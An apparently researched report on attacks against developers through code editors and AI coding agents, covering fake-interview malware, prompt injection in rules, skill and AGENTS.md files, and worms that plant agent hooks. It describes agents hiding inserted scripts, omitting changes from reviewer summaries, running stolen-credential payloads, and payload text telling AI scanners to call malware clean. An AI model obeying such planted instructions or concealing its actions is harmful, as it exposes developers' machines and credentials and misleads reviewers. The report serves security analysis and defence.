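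Microsoft had first tested a design that opened new folders in Restricted Mode, marked this with small icons, and asked about trust only when a feature needed it. Dias reports that people ignored the notification. In user studies, they thought they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. Microsoft therefore changed the design to ask when someone opens a folder, before they can look at what is inside. Word 97 had asked about macros at the same point.

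### The fake job interviews

Automatic tasks start when someone opens the folder, so developers don't have to start the same build by hand every morning. In *Automatic Script Execution In Visual Studio Code*, Mertens (2026) compares them to automatic macros in Office.

A campaign called Contagious Interview exploits the feature. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) dates the campaign to at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and take the applicant through a convincing hiring process, with technical discussions, an assignment and follow-ups. The assignment was usually to download and run a JavaScript package. In more recent attacks, the applicant only has to open the project in VS Code and trust its author. A task then downloads a backdoor, a program that lets the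 attackers control the computer. The attackers have used tasks since December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *StoatWaffle Malware* (2026), which attributes the campaign to North Korea. Trend Micro also describes a staged interview followed by a trust prompt and a task.

GitLab (2026) points out that applicants are under heavy pressure to trust the interviewer's project. They may also think they know who wrote it, since they have just been talking to the company. Melissa's victims made a similar mistake when they trusted the colleague named on the email. Restricted Mode would have stopped the task, but it would also have stopped the applicant from running or debugging the code, which was probably the assignment.

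The attackers look for cryptocurrency wallets, password manager files, cloud credentials and signing keys. The Hacker News reports that they prefer to target founders and senior engineers in the cryptocurrency business rather than junior developers. Microsoft warns that a developer's computer can also give attackers access to an employer's source code and production systems. It advises doing coding tests in a temporary virtual machine and reviewing a recruiter's repository before running anything in it. Techzine's *Misuse of VS Code tasks poses risk to developers* notes that a thorough review is often impractical for a large project, so the virtual machine seems more dependable.

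Blocking automatic tasks wouldn't end the campaign. The attackers still tell some applicants to run a package, their older method, and target others through a fake interview site that uses the ClickFix trick.

### Why Cursor left the prompt off

Cursor, an AI code editor built on VS Code, includes Workspace Trust but comes with it turned off. In September 2025, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* showed that, as a result, Cursor ran a repository's tasks without asking if they were set to run when the repository was opened. Opening a repository in Cursor therefore carried much the same risk as plugging a USB drive into an early copy of Windows XP.

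Cursor defended its choice in *Agent Security*. Restricted Mode breaks the AI features that people use Cursor for, so the company recommended a basic text editor for repositories that users don't trust. Users could still turn on Workspace Trust, and organizations could enforce it for all their staff. The company had a point about Restricted Mode, but its advice to use another editor helps only developers who are already suspicious, unlike the fake recruiters' victims.

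In September 2026, Cursor's documentation still listed Workspace Trust as off by default. Microsoft's February change to automatic tasks may have reached Cursor through the code it shares with VS Code, but a developer who relies on that should check the setting.

Zed, another code editor, has had the opposite default since December 2025 and opens new projects in Restricted Mode. It doesn't apply a project's settings or start any tool servers defined in them until the user gives permission.

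### The argument over who was at fault

On January 20, 2026, the security company Jamf published research on malicious VS Code tasks. A discussion of it on the forum Hacker News drew 301 comments. Several commenters were reminded of autorun.inf or Office macros. Daniel Imms of the VS Code team defended the trust dialog in the thread, and Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* reports the exchange.

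Imms argued that Workspace Trust was the protection against these attacks, and that it failed when people said they trusted things they didn't. The dialog's first sentence warned that VS Code might run files automatically. Turning off automatic tasks wouldn't protect someone who trusted a malicious folder, because other features and extensions could also run its code. The dialog couldn't list what would run, since that depended on the user's extensions. This is a good reason to ask a broad question. A warning only about tasks might make people think a folder without tasks was safe, and the team had already tried asking about each danger separately.

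The critics said people couldn't answer the broad question well. One had used VS Code for years without learning exactly what Restricted Mode was, and another thought the warning read like boilerplate. Others described opening unfamiliar folders in a hurry. Techzine adds that the dialog's text warned of the risk, but its design drew attention to the button for continuing.

The dialog's biggest weakness was probably that developers had to decide whether to trust a folder before they could look at it in the editor. The dialog also gave developers no way to allow autocomplete without allowing any command that a stranger had set to run when the folder opened.

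Imms was right that a malicious project is dangerous to trust even without automatic tasks, but removing those tasks makes an attack less dependable. Automatic tasks are part of VS Code itself, so attackers could count on them, whereas an attack through an extension works only if the victim has that extension.

Imms conceded some of this. He said the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109, and suggested VS Code could open temporary and system folders in Restricted Mode without asking. But he highly doubted it would ever open everything that way, because that would be a big change and add to the confusion.

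### The new defaults

Version 1.109, released on February 4, 2026, made the change Imms had promised. It turned automatic tasks off by default, according to Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), and users can turn them back on in their own settings. The setting dates from 2022, although The Hacker News describes it as new. Before then, developers could allow automatic tasks only one folder at a time, so Microsoft had loosened the restriction before tightening it in version 1.109.

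The Hacker News quotes the security company Abstract Security on two further protections. A repository's own settings can no longer turn on automatic tasks, so an attacker who controls the repository can't enable them that way. VS Code also shows a second prompt if a newly opened folder contains an automatic task, even after the user has trusted the folder. This is close to the specific warning that one researcher had asked for in the discussion, though a fake recruiter can still try to convince the user that the task is harmless.

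Attackers don't seem to have abandoned tasks immediately after the change. The Hacker News in March and GitLab in May described them as a current method, and worms also used them that year. Some of these attacks may have predated the change, and others may have worked on older versions of VS Code or editors derived from it.

In June, Microsoft made the larger change that Imms had doubted would happen. Since version 1.126, new folders have opened in Restricted Mode with a banner at the top instead of a dialog, according to the release notes from Visual Studio Code (2026). Dias had set up his own copy this way in 2021. Microsoft also removed a Trust Parent button from the page where users manage trust. The button looked just like the Trust button beside it, so people could easily trust many more folders than they meant to.

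The banner is easier to notice than the small icons of 2021, but some users may again think the editor is broken. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published figures on how many people now leave a folder restricted or how many click Trust as soon as they see the banner.

### How this compares with Office

Microsoft used similar protections in Office and VS Code, though in a different order.

| Protection | Office | VS Code |
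|---|---|---|
| A question before the user sees the content | Word 97 | 2021 |
| Content opens with active features off and a notice above it | Office 2007 | June 2026 |
| A risky feature stays off by default even after the user accepts the content | 2022, for macros from the internet | February 2026, for automatic tasks |

Microsoft took 25 years to get from the first Word prompt to the macro block, but less than five to get from the trust dialog to turning automatic tasks off by default. The second change was also easier to make because developers can still start a task by hand. They lose only a little convenience, as Windows users did when Microsoft ended AutoRun for USB drives. Microsoft could therefore apply the new default to every folder, including those with the developer's own projects. Office couldn't turn off all macros that way, so it needed the Mark of the Web.

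Microsoft can't restrict trust itself so easily. A developer who never trusts a folder can't debug the code, open a terminal or use an agent there, and most people who clone a project want to do at least one of these. The June design also has a drawback it shares with Office 2007, which is that an attacker can use the project's README to explain why developers should click Trust. This probably matters little to the fake recruiters, who persuade developers in conversation.

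Restricted Mode also keeps developers from asking VS Code's agent to check a suspicious repository. They have to trust the folder first, and then the agent can read whatever the repository's author wrote. Version 1.109 added an experimental sandbox that confines an agent's terminal commands to the project folder and blocks network access by default, but it works only on macOS and Linux, and users have to turn it on. Imms noted in the January discussion that a malicious repository might now need only a prompt injection hidden in a text file.

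## Attacks through plain-language instruction files, 2025 to 2026

Since March 2025, when Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file for Cursor, security researchers had been demonstrating attacks of the kind Imms described. These attacks don't need an automatic task or a hook. The attacker writes some sentences, and a coding agent that follows them acts with the developer's permissions.

### How the text reaches the model

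An agent's model receives its instructions in the same text as the source code, command output and error messages it reads. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the text at the start of a session as the agent's built-in instructions, followed by any skills and rules, then the developer's request. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The agent carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

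Codex keeps AGENTS.md for the whole session and treats it as trusted, according to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026). *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) explains that Claude Code adds a skill's name and description to its built-in instructions before loading the skill.

AI companies train models to give some instructions priority over others, but no fixed rule enforces this, so it can fail when an instruction file and the developer disagree. An instruction file is also hard to rank because it isn't the developer's request, yet the model is supposed to follow it on anything the request leaves open, such as which command runs the tests. Most requests leave nearly everything open, so an attacker seldom has to contradict the developer and can usually just add a step that the developer didn't mention.

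### Why no parser can pick out the harmful sentence

Office's defenses depended on finding macros, which are code in a known part of the file. Word couldn't distinguish harmful macros from useful ones, but it didn't need to, because it could disable them all and the user could still read the document.

An instruction file has no separate part to turn off. A line telling the agent to run a setup script is useful if the script creates a test database and harmful if it steals passwords. The script itself is in another file, or on a server where the attacker can change it later. Schmotz and colleagues argue that using another model as a scanner helps only partly, since it would have to distinguish near-identical actions, such as sharing a file with the team and sharing it with an outsider.

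A tool can refuse to load an instruction file at all, just as Office blocks all macros in a downloaded workbook. A Word document with macros disabled can't run them, whatever text it contains. But a coding agent without its instruction file still reads the README, code comments and error messages, and it may act on instructions in any of them. The comparison with macros is weakest here because Microsoft could separate reading a document from running its code, whereas a coding agent has to act on what it reads to be useful.

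### Hidden characters in rules files, March 2025

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how Pillar Security's researchers hid instructions in a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages. They encoded the instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which the model could read but people couldn't see, even when reviewing a proposed change on GitHub.

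When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple HTML page, it added a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled and didn't mention the line in its reply. The hidden text described the script as a security requirement and included an instruction not to mention it. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. Karliner doesn't give the number of attempts, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often.

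Cursor replied that users were responsible for the risk, and kept to that position after Pillar sent more detail. At first, GitHub similarly said that users must review Copilot's suggestions, but on May 1 it began warning users on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text.

Software can solve the problem of hidden characters by listing every invisible character in a file. A warning makes more sense than a ban, since some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as setting the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text. But the characters only hide instructions from reviewers, and an attacker who can make an instruction look routine doesn't need them.

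### Text that copies itself, September 2025

*Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) added a way for the instructions to spread. Yeung, who works for the security company HiddenLayer, hid text in a README comment, which is invisible when a website displays the formatted page. The text was disguised as a software license that required every file in the project to include a copy of it.

Yeung then asked Cursor to create a project from a template containing this README. Cursor inserted Yeung's test code into the project and wrote a new README that included the original hidden text. Anyone who used that project as a template could pass the text on again. Three other agents, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the hidden text to new files. Yeung thinks the trick worked partly because models treat software licenses as important, and partly because the formatting imitated a user's request.

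The attack resembles Concept, the Word virus of 1995. Both were nearly harmless demonstrations that spread through files people thought were only for reading. But Concept copied itself into Word's global template, so Word kept infecting documents after the user closed the first one, whereas Yeung's text stayed in the project's files and could spread only when an agent had one of them in its context.

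Word also copied Concept's macros exactly every time, while a model may shorten the text, leave it out or mention it to the user. Yeung concedes that changes to many files at once are fairly easy to spot, and that some agents show the comment as they write it. These weaknesses may help explain why the worms that spread through repositories in 2026 relied on hooks, which run whether or not a model follows instructions.

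### Skills and dependencies, October 2025 to April 2026

Schmotz and colleagues published their attack in October 2025, the month Anthropic introduced skills. They took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added a one-line instruction for the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

When the researchers asked Claude Code to change a slide, it requested permission to run Python commands, and they chose "Yes, and don't ask again". That approval also covered the backup script, so Claude Code uploaded the file without asking again and reported that it had made a backup. The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not report a success rate.

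In Claude's web version, a network rule stopped the upload because it allowed outgoing traffic only to package managers. The researchers then adapted the skill so that Claude's reply included a link containing a password from the presentation. Opening the link would have sent the password to the attacker.

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published by NVIDIA in April 2026, describes an attack in which a dependency, meaning outside code that a project downloads and uses, creates a new instruction file. A malicious library for the Go programming language could detect that it was running inside Codex and write its own AGENTS.md. The file instructed Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of the summary for reviewers. The attack also used comments in the code to mislead the model that wrote the summary.

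OpenAI concluded that this was not much riskier than an ordinary compromised dependency, according to a summary on daily.dev. That is reasonable for the developer's own machine, where a malicious library can already run code during the build. But the instruction file also lets the attacker change the project's source code through edits that look like the agent's normal work. A tool that labels files when they arrive from the internet could also miss the instruction file, because a program on the developer's machine wrote it later.

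### How the developer's request changes the risk

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a study of how a developer's request affects how often attacks from a poisoned repository succeed against an agent. They put the harmful code in build and test files rather than instruction files, so their results show how often an agent runs a stranger's code while working, not how often it follows harmful instructions written in plain language.

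The experiment used 20 popular open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The planted code tried to send a system file to a dummy server inside an isolated container. An attack counted as successful only if the server received the data. In half the runs the harmful command was in the build or test file itself, and in the other half that file called a script in a deeper folder.

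The researchers varied three parts of the agent's instructions:

- **Task:** set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature.
- **Wording:** neutral, chatty and vague, very terse, or careless with typing errors. The last three styles came from real prompts on social media.
- **Skills and rules:** none, ordinary skills, or ordinary skills plus security rules.

This gave 48 combinations with 40 runs each, or 1,920 runs. The agent was Codex running GPT-5.4, and it could act without asking for approval. Another model read each transcript to decide whether Codex had warned the user. On a sample of 192 transcripts, that model and human reviewers found the same warning rate, 10.4%.

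| Task | Attack succeeded | Codex warned the user | Codex finished the task and the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the developer asked for the tests as when they asked for a bug fix. (The paper gives the ratio as 4.5, which doesn't match its own rates.) Codex probably ran less of the poisoned code when fixing bugs. It wasn't more careful, since it almost never warned anyone.

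Codex noticed the problem much more often during setup than during the other tasks. In one setup run on axios, a JavaScript library, it checked the build file, found a suspicious command and warned the user before anything ran. In a matching run where the user asked it to run the tests, it treated the poisoned test file as part of the test harness and kept fixing and rerunning the tests without comment. Part of this difference may be because the poisoned file was a build file in the setup task and a test file in the others.

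The attack could work even when Codex didn't read the poisoned file. In the test runs without skills, Codex read the file 72% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 51% of the runs where it did. The overall success rate was 45%, which implies that the attack also succeeded in about 27% of the runs where Codex never read the file. Training a model to recognize malicious code can't help when the model runs the code without reading it.

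The wording mattered less. The attack succeeded in 25.8% of runs with neutral wording, 26.5% with careless, 21.1% with chatty and 20.5% with terse. Only the terse style differed significantly from neutral (p = 0.036), and that evidence is weak. The researchers had picked the three non-neutral styles out of 15 because they stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant.

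The paper also explains the effect of terse requests in two conflicting ways. It suggests in one passage that Codex explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the poison, and in another that Codex simply does less. The second explanation fits the data better, because with terse requests Codex read the poisoned file about as often, gave slightly fewer warnings and finished fewer tasks (55% against 62%). In the paper's example, a keyboard firmware project, Codex ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the poisoned tests. However, Codex was resolving a reported issue in that run, and terse wording didn't reduce successful attacks on such tasks overall. The reduction came from setup and test requests.

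When ordinary skills included security rules, such as bans on running unverified code and requirements to confirm before making network requests, the warning rate rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, but that difference could be chance. The warnings often came too late to stop the code. A team that puts similar rules in AGENTS.md may get more warnings, but it shouldn't rely on the rules to prevent attacks.

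Zhu and colleagues also compared agents without any skills or rules. The attack succeeded in 22.6% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 23.0% with the newer GPT-5.5. It succeeded in 7.7% of runs for OpenCode, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.4, and in 6.6% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenCode and Claude Code are safer for the same amount of work. According to an appendix, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed tasks in 37% of these runs, OpenCode in 21% and Claude Code in none. These figures are hard to reconcile with the higher completion rates elsewhere in the paper, and the zero may be a recording error. But if they are roughly right, some agents may have avoided the poison because they got less done.

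### Skill files that agents said they would follow

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates, largely because they measured something different. They started with 471 Linux commands from a public collection that security teams use to rehearse attacks. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 malicious skill files. Each file presented its command as a required "preflight" step before any other work.

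The researchers tested Gemini CLI with gemini-3-flash and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with qwen3-coder-plus. They asked the agents to build a simple web app, approved all actions in advance and limited each run to 120 seconds. Across 5,629 completed runs, they classed Gemini CLI as exploited in 95.5% to 96.1% of its runs and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figures come from a majority vote of three models that read the transcripts. The higher figures also count runs with clear statements of intent that the vote missed.

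"Exploited" means that the agent said it would run the command or reported having run it. A separate check confirmed execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues plausibly blame the time limit and the sandbox, but their results still measure willingness rather than harm. Zhu and colleagues counted an attack only when data reached the server. The two studies therefore can't show whether Gemini CLI is more vulnerable than Codex.

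Even willingness was hard to judge for Qwen Code. Its rate would have been 94.8% based on one of the three judging models and 22.4% based on another. One of the researchers then labeled a sample focused on disputed transcripts, without seeing the votes. The resulting estimate was 70.9%, close to the majority vote.

Yang and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound, because attackers could use more elaborate tricks. But the researchers' request also encouraged the agents to comply, because it told them to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping for input. The rates might have been lower with a more ordinary request.

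The agents refused on safety grounds in only 2% of all runs. When Qwen Code didn't comply, it usually never mentioned the preflight step. In 74 runs it skipped the step as irrelevant to building a web app, which Gemini CLI never did. Skipping irrelevant steps could be valuable, since an agent may recognize that a step is irrelevant even when it can't tell whether the step is malicious. It would help less against an attacker who chose a step that fits the task, such as a backup after editing a presentation.

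AI companies have released newer models since these studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the effect of the task may last longer, because it appeared with every agent and model Zhu and colleagues tested.

### Malicious skills in registries, and the scanners that look for them

Malicious skills seem to be rare. According to Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested the behavior of 98,380 skills from community registries and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630.

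*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the skills flagged by marketplace scanners still looked suspicious when compared with the GitHub projects they belonged to. The researchers collected 238,180 different skills. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers then checked some flagged skills against their projects, and only 15 of 2,887 combinations of skill and project still looked suspicious. A skill that reads cloud passwords, for example, may look alarming on its own but make sense in a project for managing cloud servers.

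This comparison helps clear honest authors, but it could also clear an attacker who controls the whole repository and writes documentation to match the skill. A project's age and popularity are harder to fake. However, Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 listed skills. One of those skills had been installed more than 1,000 times. An attacker who took over a repository could make a skill with a good record malicious without changing its listing.

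Better scanners can reduce the false alarms. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches a skill for 530 suspicious patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model. In the paper's tests on 1,650 skills, 9.1% of which were malicious, the scanner caught 77% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. Two existing tools wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4%.

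Even a 1.1% error rate produces many false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If SkillGate did equally well on the 98,380 skills in the registry survey, it would catch about 121 of the 157 malicious ones but also flag about 1,110 harmless ones, so only one alarm in ten would be real. A marketplace could check that many by hand, but a developer who saw the alarms might soon learn to ignore them.

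The test also assumed that attackers didn't know about the scanner. If none of the patterns match a file, SkillGate by default passes it without showing it to the language model. An attacker who knew this could try to describe the harmful step in ordinary words.

### A repository without the payload, June 2026

On June 25, 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI, showed how an agent could install malware that wasn't in the repository. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe these steps:

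1. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running.
2. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages the project needs.
3. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error message. The message explains that the program needs initializing and gives the command.
4. Claude Code runs the command, as it would to fix any routine error.
5. The command starts a script that looks up a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory, and runs the text it finds there. The attacker controls the record.
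6. The attacker gains control of the computer with the developer's permissions. The terminal shows only two lines about a normal setup.

The repository contained a script that fetched text from the internet and ran it, although the final payload was elsewhere. Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The claim about scanners seems too strong, because a scanner with a rule against such scripts could flag this one, as could a careful reviewer. They don't report how many times they tried the attack.

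A reviewer still couldn't know what the script would fetch, since the attacker can change the payload at any time by editing the DNS record, without changing any file in the repository. Content-bound approval wouldn't detect the change because the script's hash would stay the same.

The demonstration also shows the limits of blocking instruction files by name. A mail filter can stop .docm attachments because ordinary .docx files can't hold macros. But in the demonstration, Claude Code followed setup notes and an error message, neither of which has to be in a file called CLAUDE.md. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that an ordinary README helped lead both Claude Code and Codex to run a malicious program during a security review, even though a second model was checking their commands.

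A tool that ignores a stranger's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md removes text that the agent would otherwise load at the start of every session and treat as guidance. The attacker then has to rely on the agent finding the instruction elsewhere and following it. But no tool could block every file that might contain an instruction, because an agent that ignored READMEs and error messages would struggle to set up a project.

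Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show developers everything a setup command will run, including scripts and anything they download. This would help with simple scripts, but a script can decide what to download while it runs, and many developers wouldn't read the list. Restricting what a command can do can stop an attack even if neither the model nor the developer recognizes it. For example, the network rule in Claude's web version stopped the fake backup script in October 2025 even though the model had followed the malicious skill.

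## Worms that spread through agent hooks, 2026

The attacks on plain-language instruction files were mostly demonstrations by researchers, but in the spring of 2026, criminals used executable settings to spread a real worm. It stole access tokens from developers' computers and used them to add launcher files to the repositories those developers could change. Anyone who then opened one of those repositories could be infected too.

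### From packages to repositories

The worm belongs to the Shai-Hulud family, which first spread in September 2025 through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Researchers call the May 2026 version Mini Shai-Hulud and link it to a criminal group named TeamPCP. Its source code appeared on a hacking forum on May 12, according to Socura's *Supply Chain Worm Campaign Updates* (2026). After that, anyone could build a variant, so the later waves may have come from more than one group.

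| Date in 2026 | Name of the worm | What it reached |
|---|---|---|
| May 11 | Mini Shai-Hulud | 42 npm packages from TanStack, a set of web development libraries, and some others |
| May 19 | Mini Shai-Hulud | durabletask, a Microsoft package on PyPI, the registry for Python |
| June 1 | Miasma | 32 npm packages from Red Hat |
| June 3 | Miasma | 57 more npm packages and, separately, repositories on GitHub |
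| June 5 | Miasma | The durabletask repository on GitHub |
| June 8 | Hades | Scientific packages on PyPI |

Reports give different dates for Miasma because they describe different attacks. The two attacks on durabletask were 17 days apart, although some reports give the gap as a month.

According to Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, the worm added a session-start hook for Claude Code and an automatic task for VS Code to the victim's projects. But it mainly reached new computers through poisoned packages that people installed. On June 3, the attackers also put the payload directly into GitHub repositories, so a developer could run it without installing anything. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* notes that this version added launchers for Gemini CLI and Cursor.

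Hades went further, with code that the security company StepSecurity found looks for the rule and settings files of 14 AI tools, including Codex and Copilot. It still reached its first victims through packages. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* lists six, all published within a minute, while StepSecurity lists 29.

### How one theft leads to the next

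Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, describes a cycle that continues even after a registry removes the original package:

1. A developer installs a poisoned package or opens an infected repository. The payload runs with that developer's permissions.
2. It collects tokens and passwords for GitHub, package registries and cloud services, encrypts them and uploads them to a new public repository on GitHub.
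3. It uses the stolen GitHub token to list every repository the developer can write to.
4. It commits launcher files to those repositories.
5. A colleague gets the new files and opens the folder. The payload runs again, and the colleague's token starts the next round.

Two-factor authentication doesn't interrupt this, because it protects the login and a token lets software skip the login.

According to Tenable, the worms also search the developer's home directory for agent settings. A hook in a personal settings file can run in every project, so deleting the infected repository would not remove the hook. Concept got the same advantage in 1995 by copying itself into Word's global template.

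Researchers have documented the commits in step 4 much better than the infections in step 5. Fogel found about 88 encrypted bundles of stolen credentials on two hijacked GitHub accounts, so the payload clearly ran on victims' machines. But the bundles don't show whether a package or a hook started it. Microsoft's researchers had a similar problem in 2011, when they tried to work out how many infections AutoRun had caused.

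### The commit to mantine-datatable

Ionut-Cristian Florescu maintains mantine-datatable, which displays tables in web applications and is downloaded about 371,000 times a month. At 22:38 UTC on June 3, a commit appeared in its repository under the name of GitHub's automation service. Florescu (2026) reports in *The Bot That Never Was* that the commit message described a routine dependency update, but the commit updated no dependencies. It touched six files, and five served only to start the sixth, a 4.3-megabyte script that stole credentials.

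| Launcher | What set it off | What started the script |
|---|---|---|
| .claude/settings.json | The start of a Claude Code session | Claude Code |
| .gemini/settings.json | The start of a Gemini CLI session | Gemini CLI |
| .vscode/tasks.json | Opening the folder in VS Code | VS Code |
| package.json | Running the project's tests | npm |
| .cursor/rules/setup.mdc | Work with Cursor's agent | The model, if it followed the rule |

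Other repositories in the campaign had launchers for the PHP and Ruby package managers as well, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*.

The same commit reached four more of Florescu's repositories within 49 seconds. Its message included a tag that makes GitHub skip automated tests, so no test run alerted him. Florescu (2026) reports in *Miasma worm, Part 2* that he at first missed half of the damage, a second malicious commit on another branch of each repository. These commits carried his name and false dates as early as November 2023. Searching for the fake automation account would not have found them, so he recommends checking every branch for the payload file, .github/setup.js.

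GitHub's logs later showed that the attacker had got in with a token Florescu created in January for GitHub's command-line tool. He had wiped and rebuilt both of his computers in mid-May as a precaution, but doing that doesn't cancel tokens on GitHub's side. He doesn't know where the attacker got the token, but thinks a poisoned TanStack package is the most likely source. The worm never published an infected version of his packages because his npm tokens had expired.

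### Which launchers needed the model

Four of the five launchers named a command that ordinary software ran, so they didn't depend on the model.

The Cursor rule was a prompt injection, written in plain language, that presented running the script as a necessary part of project setup. It applied whatever file the developer was working on. Nobody seems to have measured how often Cursor's agent followed it. A refusal might not have protected the developer, because Cursor could have run the VS Code task first, unless the developer's copy of Cursor blocked automatic tasks.

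An agent could also trigger the test launcher, much as agents triggered the planted test files in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. An agent working on mantine-datatable would have had the same good reason to run the test command.

Automatic tasks had been off by default in up-to-date copies of VS Code since February, so SafeDep's first report overstates the risk for those copies when it says that opening the folder ran the payload with no further interaction. SafeDep's second report says that most of these files run only after the user accepts a trust prompt. But the prompt offered less protection against this worm than against a stranger's project. Claude Code saves the answer for each repository, so it would not show the prompt again when a longtime contributor downloaded the new commit. Some agents check hook approval separately.

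Hades used both approaches on more tools. According to Fogel, it could give Windsurf, Copilot and Aider written instructions, as Miasma did with Cursor. Fogel argues that the two approaches need different controls, since blocking automatic commands does not stop written instructions.

The payload also contained text aimed at AI models. StepSecurity found instructions at the top of the Hades script for any AI scanner to report the file as clean. The security company Socket, cited by Fogel, found a comment meant to make a cautious model refuse to analyze the file. Either could cause a security team that relied only on a model's verdict to miss the malware.

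### What happened to Microsoft's 73 repositories

On June 5, someone pushed a malicious commit to Azure/durabletask, the repository for a Microsoft tool that manages long-running tasks. In *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, an analysis for StepSecurity, Kurmi (2026) found that the commit was presented as a code change but only added the payload and four launchers. It was falsely dated March 2020 and came from the same contributor's account as the May attack on the durabletask package.

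Kurmi gives three possible reasons. The contributor may not have replaced every token after May, the worm may have stolen a new one when the contributor opened an infected repository, or the commit may have been made under the contributor's name with someone else's token. In *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*, Toulas (2026) says an incomplete clean-up is the suspected cause but is unconfirmed.

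Later that day, 73 repositories in four of Microsoft's GitHub organizations went offline. Many reports treated all 73 as infected. The Hacker News (2026) called them compromised, and Ars Technica's *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* referred to dozens of compromised packages, although the 73 were source repositories. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, however, said the exact extent of the breach was unclear.

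The figure of 73 comes from OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which listed the disabled repositories and called their link to the worm circumstantial at that point. Public evidence of infection exists for two of them. Kurmi documents the commit to Azure/durabletask, and SafeDep found the launcher files there and in Azure-Samples/llm-fine-tuning. The other 71 may have been infected too, or Microsoft may have taken them down as a precaution. Microsoft said only that it had removed some repositories "as we investigated potential malicious content".

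It isn't clear how the 73 repositories were chosen. They included nearly all the code for Azure Functions, a cloud service, but also documentation for Windows drivers and a performance tool for Apple devices. Kurmi checked 16 similar Azure Functions repositories and found them all still online, while the contributor's personal copy of one project went offline in the same sweep. The pattern would fit an attempt to block everything the stolen account could write to, but that is a guess.

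The often-quoted figure of 105 seconds is how long the sweep lasted, from the first repository going offline to the last. Toulas writes that the incident was contained in that time, but Kurmi puts the sweep hours after the malicious commit.

The sweep also broke other companies' automated deployments, because one of the disabled repositories held the official GitHub component for deploying Azure Functions. A Microsoft employee first suggested a policy violation, then 12 minutes later called it "an internal management issue". On June 8, Microsoft said some repositories were back and others might stay offline. Toulas reported the next day that all of them had returned and were considered clean.

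### How many other repositories had the launchers

Kurmi counted at least 113 infected repositories across the campaign, and SafeDep counted 121 in one report and 123 in the other. The differences are small enough to come from searching on different days and don't point to separate outbreaks. SafeDep's 123 already includes the two Microsoft repositories, so adding the 73 repositories would count those two twice and treat the other 71 as proven infections.

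The true number was probably higher. SafeDep used GitHub's code search to look for repositories with both the Claude Code and Gemini CLI launchers. That search covers only a project's main branch, so it would have missed commits like the ones on Florescu's side branches. It also skips large files such as the payload, so it can find an infected repository only through its small launchers.

None of these figures is a count of infected computers. Microsoft notified customers who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories, but described their number only as small. A popular repository could have infected many computers, or none if nobody opened it that week in a tool that would run the malicious code.

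### Compared with an AutoRun worm

Miasma resembles the USB worms of 2008 closely in how it worked.

| | AutoRun worm | Miasma on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | autorun.inf, naming a program on the drive | Settings files naming a script in the repository, plus one written instruction |
| Trigger | Plugging in or opening the drive, or accepting the default option | Starting an agent, opening the folder or running the tests |
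| Medium | USB drives and shared network drives | Repositories that a stolen token could change |
| Reach | Anyone who used an infected drive | Anyone who downloaded and opened an infected repository |

In both cases, the launcher was a small text file, and the victim was doing something ordinary. A legitimate feature read the file as intended, so patching a bug would not have helped.

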